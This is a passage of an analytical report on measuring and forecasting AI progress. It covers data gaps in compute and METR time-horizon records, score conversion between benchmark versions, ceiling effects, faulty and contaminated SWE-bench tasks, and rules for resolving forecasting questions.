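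### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from trends in computing power but found the public data inadequate for this. He instead audited the data as they stood on 12 August 2026. His record covers 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with downloadable weights.

To relate the computing power used in training to METR's task time horizons, an analyst needs both numbers for the same systems. Costa found estimates of training compute for 43 systems and METR measurements for 26, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR measurement. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Because the data aren't missing at random, the seven systems may not represent the rest.

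METR's revised time horizon programme also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Costa calculates that this makes the record only as diverse as one with 1.85 equally represented sources. A flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52 results, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

METR's 73% share may be overstated. METR measured 26 systems at both the 50% and the 80% success rate, which makes exactly 52 results, so the count appears to include each system twice. Counting each once would lower METR's share to 26 out of 45, or 58%. Costa also chose systems partly because they had the data his original analysis needed, which probably raised METR's share because its programme was central to that analysis.

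He says the 62 systems are not a complete set and lists four known omissions. Companies may have much fuller records than the public. The audit is good evidence that outsiders can't reliably forecast closed models from training compute, but it doesn't show that other kinds of forecast fail. Forecasters can still extrapolate from release dates, as Pimpale and colleagues did.

### Linking an old version to a new one

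When a test's makers replace it, a grader can try to convert scores from one version to the other using systems that took both. Costa uses a straight line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

The function g puts the scores on a chosen scale, such as a log or logit scale. If β is 1, the new version moves every score by the same amount on that scale, so a single correction is enough. If β is not 1, the new version also stretches or compresses the differences between systems.

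For METR's original and revised tasks, Costa measured g in doublings and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A tenfold rise in the time horizon on the old tasks therefore corresponds to about a sixteenfold rise on the new ones, since 10^1.206 ≈ 16. A correct forecast of a tenfold rise on the old tasks would look much too cautious if scored on the new ones.

This slope comes from only seven systems. Leaving out any one of them gives a value between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system is responsible for the result. But the slope's uncertainty interval is wide, and a tenfold rise could become anything from 10.5-fold to 25-fold. The same regression on the seven pairs of figures that METR published in January gives 1.26, and METR's correction in March probably explains the difference. Costa's method also treats the old measurements as exact, and errors in them would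 tend to make the slope too low.

The stretching isn't surprising, because METR changed much of the test. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, leaving 102 of the 228 tasks in the new version unchanged.

The second comparison is between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and answer options. It uses six systems, and the result depends on the scale:

| Scale | Slope |
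|---|---|
| Logits | 0.976 |
| Probits (a similar scale based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

On the logit scale, MMLU-Pro scores look like MMLU scores with a constant subtracted. Such a shift can still widen gaps in percentage points. For example, a drop of one logit would turn 90% into 77% and 80% into 60%, so a 10-point gap would become a 17-point gap.

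Six systems are too few to show that logits solve the problem. The confidence interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, and the comparison could reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 systems for MMLU and 31 for METR's tasks, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Few benchmark makers run that many systems on both versions, so most conversions will be rough.

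### Scores near the ceiling

Suppose two people forecast 90% and 99% on a test of 100 questions, and the best system has a 95% chance of answering each one correctly. Its score will usually fall between 91% and 99%, and there is about a 38% chance that luck alone puts it closer to the forecast of 90%. If the score is exactly 95%, the forecast of 99% is closer in percentage points (4 against 5), but the forecast of 90% is closer in logits (0.75 against 1.65). If the answer key is wrong on six questions, a perfect system scores 94%, and the forecast of 90% is closer in percentage points too. Because luck, the choice of scale and errors in the key can each change which forecast is closer, the result is very weak evidence of which person understood AI better.

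Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the test allows. If the scores are close together but not near a ceiling, they call it stagnated, and a new kind of model may start the scores rising again. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in their scores:

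saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the gap

By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks studied were highly saturated. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those over five, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one assumption. The index replaces the number of questions with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating, so it treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. If the best model on that test scored 82% and the fifth-best 78%, the index would be 0.89, which is highly saturated, whereas using all 500 questions would give 0.08, which is not. Akhtar and colleagues found that using the full number of questions left the ranking of benchmarks similar, but only 18% of benchmarks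 kept the same saturation label. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half of benchmarks are saturated.

METR's time horizons also have a ceiling problem, which can give a better model a lower score. Claude Opus 4.6 fails a few very short tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) adds that if faulty tasks capped success at 98%, every model's 99% time horizon would be zero.

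### Faulty questions and contamination

SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty questions can affect an actual grade. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be

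(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%

The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 88%, so it would have been impossible to reach.

In practice the limit isn't that strict, because models had seen some of the answers. The test uses public code, and OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions from memory. This is called contamination, which means that test material has entered a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

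The two flaws push the score in opposite directions. If 31 of the problems Claude Opus 4.5 solved to set the 2025 record of 80.9% were among the 82 faulty ones, it solved about 373 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%. The survey's forecast, which was 7 points too high on the full benchmark, would then be about 1 point too low on the sound problems alone.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, since a rival held the record, but it did report contamination in its own model. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro as well, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so if that estimate is right, the top model must have passed some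 of the broken tasks. It could have done so because some tests accepted incomplete repairs.

Keeping the questions secret may help against contamination, but Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it prevents saturation. Their evidence is thin, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### Subsets, missing scores and unreleased models

A model can get very different scores on part of a test and on all of it. When METR recalculated its time horizons without the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The answer to a forecasting question about whether Claude Opus 4.6 would pass ten hours therefore depends on which tasks are counted. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Contamination is another possible cause, but Anthropic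 told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model is good at that type of work in general.

A record based on published scores is also a minimum, because companies and evaluators choose what to publish. If laboratories abandon a test, as may have happened with SQuAD, its record stops rising even if models keep improving. METR warns readers not to assume that its list includes all of the most capable models. In May 2026, it had no measurements for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

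Unreleased models create the opposite problem. Experimental systems won the 2025 Olympiad gold that counted in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and a rule limited to public models would have excluded them. Both rules are reasonable, but including unreleased models measures what laboratories can do, while limiting the count to public models measures what customers can use. A forecaster needs to know which rule applies before choosing a number.

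### A resolution rule and what it costs

Costa asks forecasters to specify the target, the test version, the full setup, the data behind the trend, the independence of the sources and the scoring method. The rule below turns several of these requirements into instructions for a grader, and question writers would need to settle it before anyone forecasts.

| Dispute | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The test changes | Use a copy saved on the day the question opens, and convert newer scores only by a formula agreed in advance | Someone must keep running an ageing test that models may have memorised |
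| Setup and budget | Record one score with a fixed scaffold, token limit and single attempt, and another with any setup | Two forecasts per question |
| Eligible models | Count models on general sale by the deadline, and list unreleased ones separately | The main record lags behind the laboratories |
| Grading | Name an independent organisation to run and grade the test | Staff time and computing power |
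| Late results and corrections | Accept measurements for 60 days after the deadline, then keep the grade fixed | Some known errors stay in the record |
| Faulty questions | Have experts estimate the ceiling, and treat forecasts above it as tied | An audit for every benchmark |
| No published score | Have the named organisation run the leading models, and cancel the question only if it can't | Lost questions |

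Evaluations are expensive to run. A METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, with people checking suspicious results. The UK AI Security Institute's protocol allowed each model up to 30 billion tokens on SWE-Bench Pro alone (100 tasks, ten attempts per task and 30 million tokens per attempt). Graders can't always save money by waiting, because companies withdraw models. This is partly why METR remeasured only 14 of 33 models when it revised its tasks.

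A less obvious drawback of fixing the setup is that a scaffold from 2026 may work poorly with the models of 2030, so a fixed setup gradually becomes a worse measure of what AI can do. The second score, with any setup allowed, reduces this problem but lets people argue again about what is fair. For a small forecasting project, the most useful parts are probably the saved copy, the list of eligible models and the fixed date for final grades, which take very little work.

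Cancelling forecasting questions should be a last resort. Benchmarks usually become unusable because scores rise quickly, so cancelling the questions about them would remove many of the cases in which forecasters expected too little progress. Recording the outcome as a lower bound, such as "at least 95%", keeps that evidence, even if the exact size of the error is unknown.

### What a correct forecast says about wider capability

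A correct forecast of a benchmark score applies under stated conditions and may not transfer even to a similar test. Ho and colleagues checked how well individual benchmarks predict METR's time horizons for models left out of the fitting. Predictions based on SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average, although both measures are largely about software. Specialisation may be one reason, since Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability suggested and lower on GeoBench, a test with images, while Google's models showed the reverse.

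Benchmarks also favour work that a computer can check. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the agents it tested did worse on messier ones. The November tests by Kinniment and colleagues included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those two tasks can't establish that models have generally weak judgment, but they show that models with long time horizons on checkable software tasks can still do poorly on other work.

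The same caution applies to forecasts of the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these subjects, and automatic checking makes them easier to train for. Someone who correctly forecast that acceleration has shown skill at predicting AI progress in those subjects. Testing whether she can also predict progress in management or scientific judgment would require separate forecasts with outcomes that people can grade.
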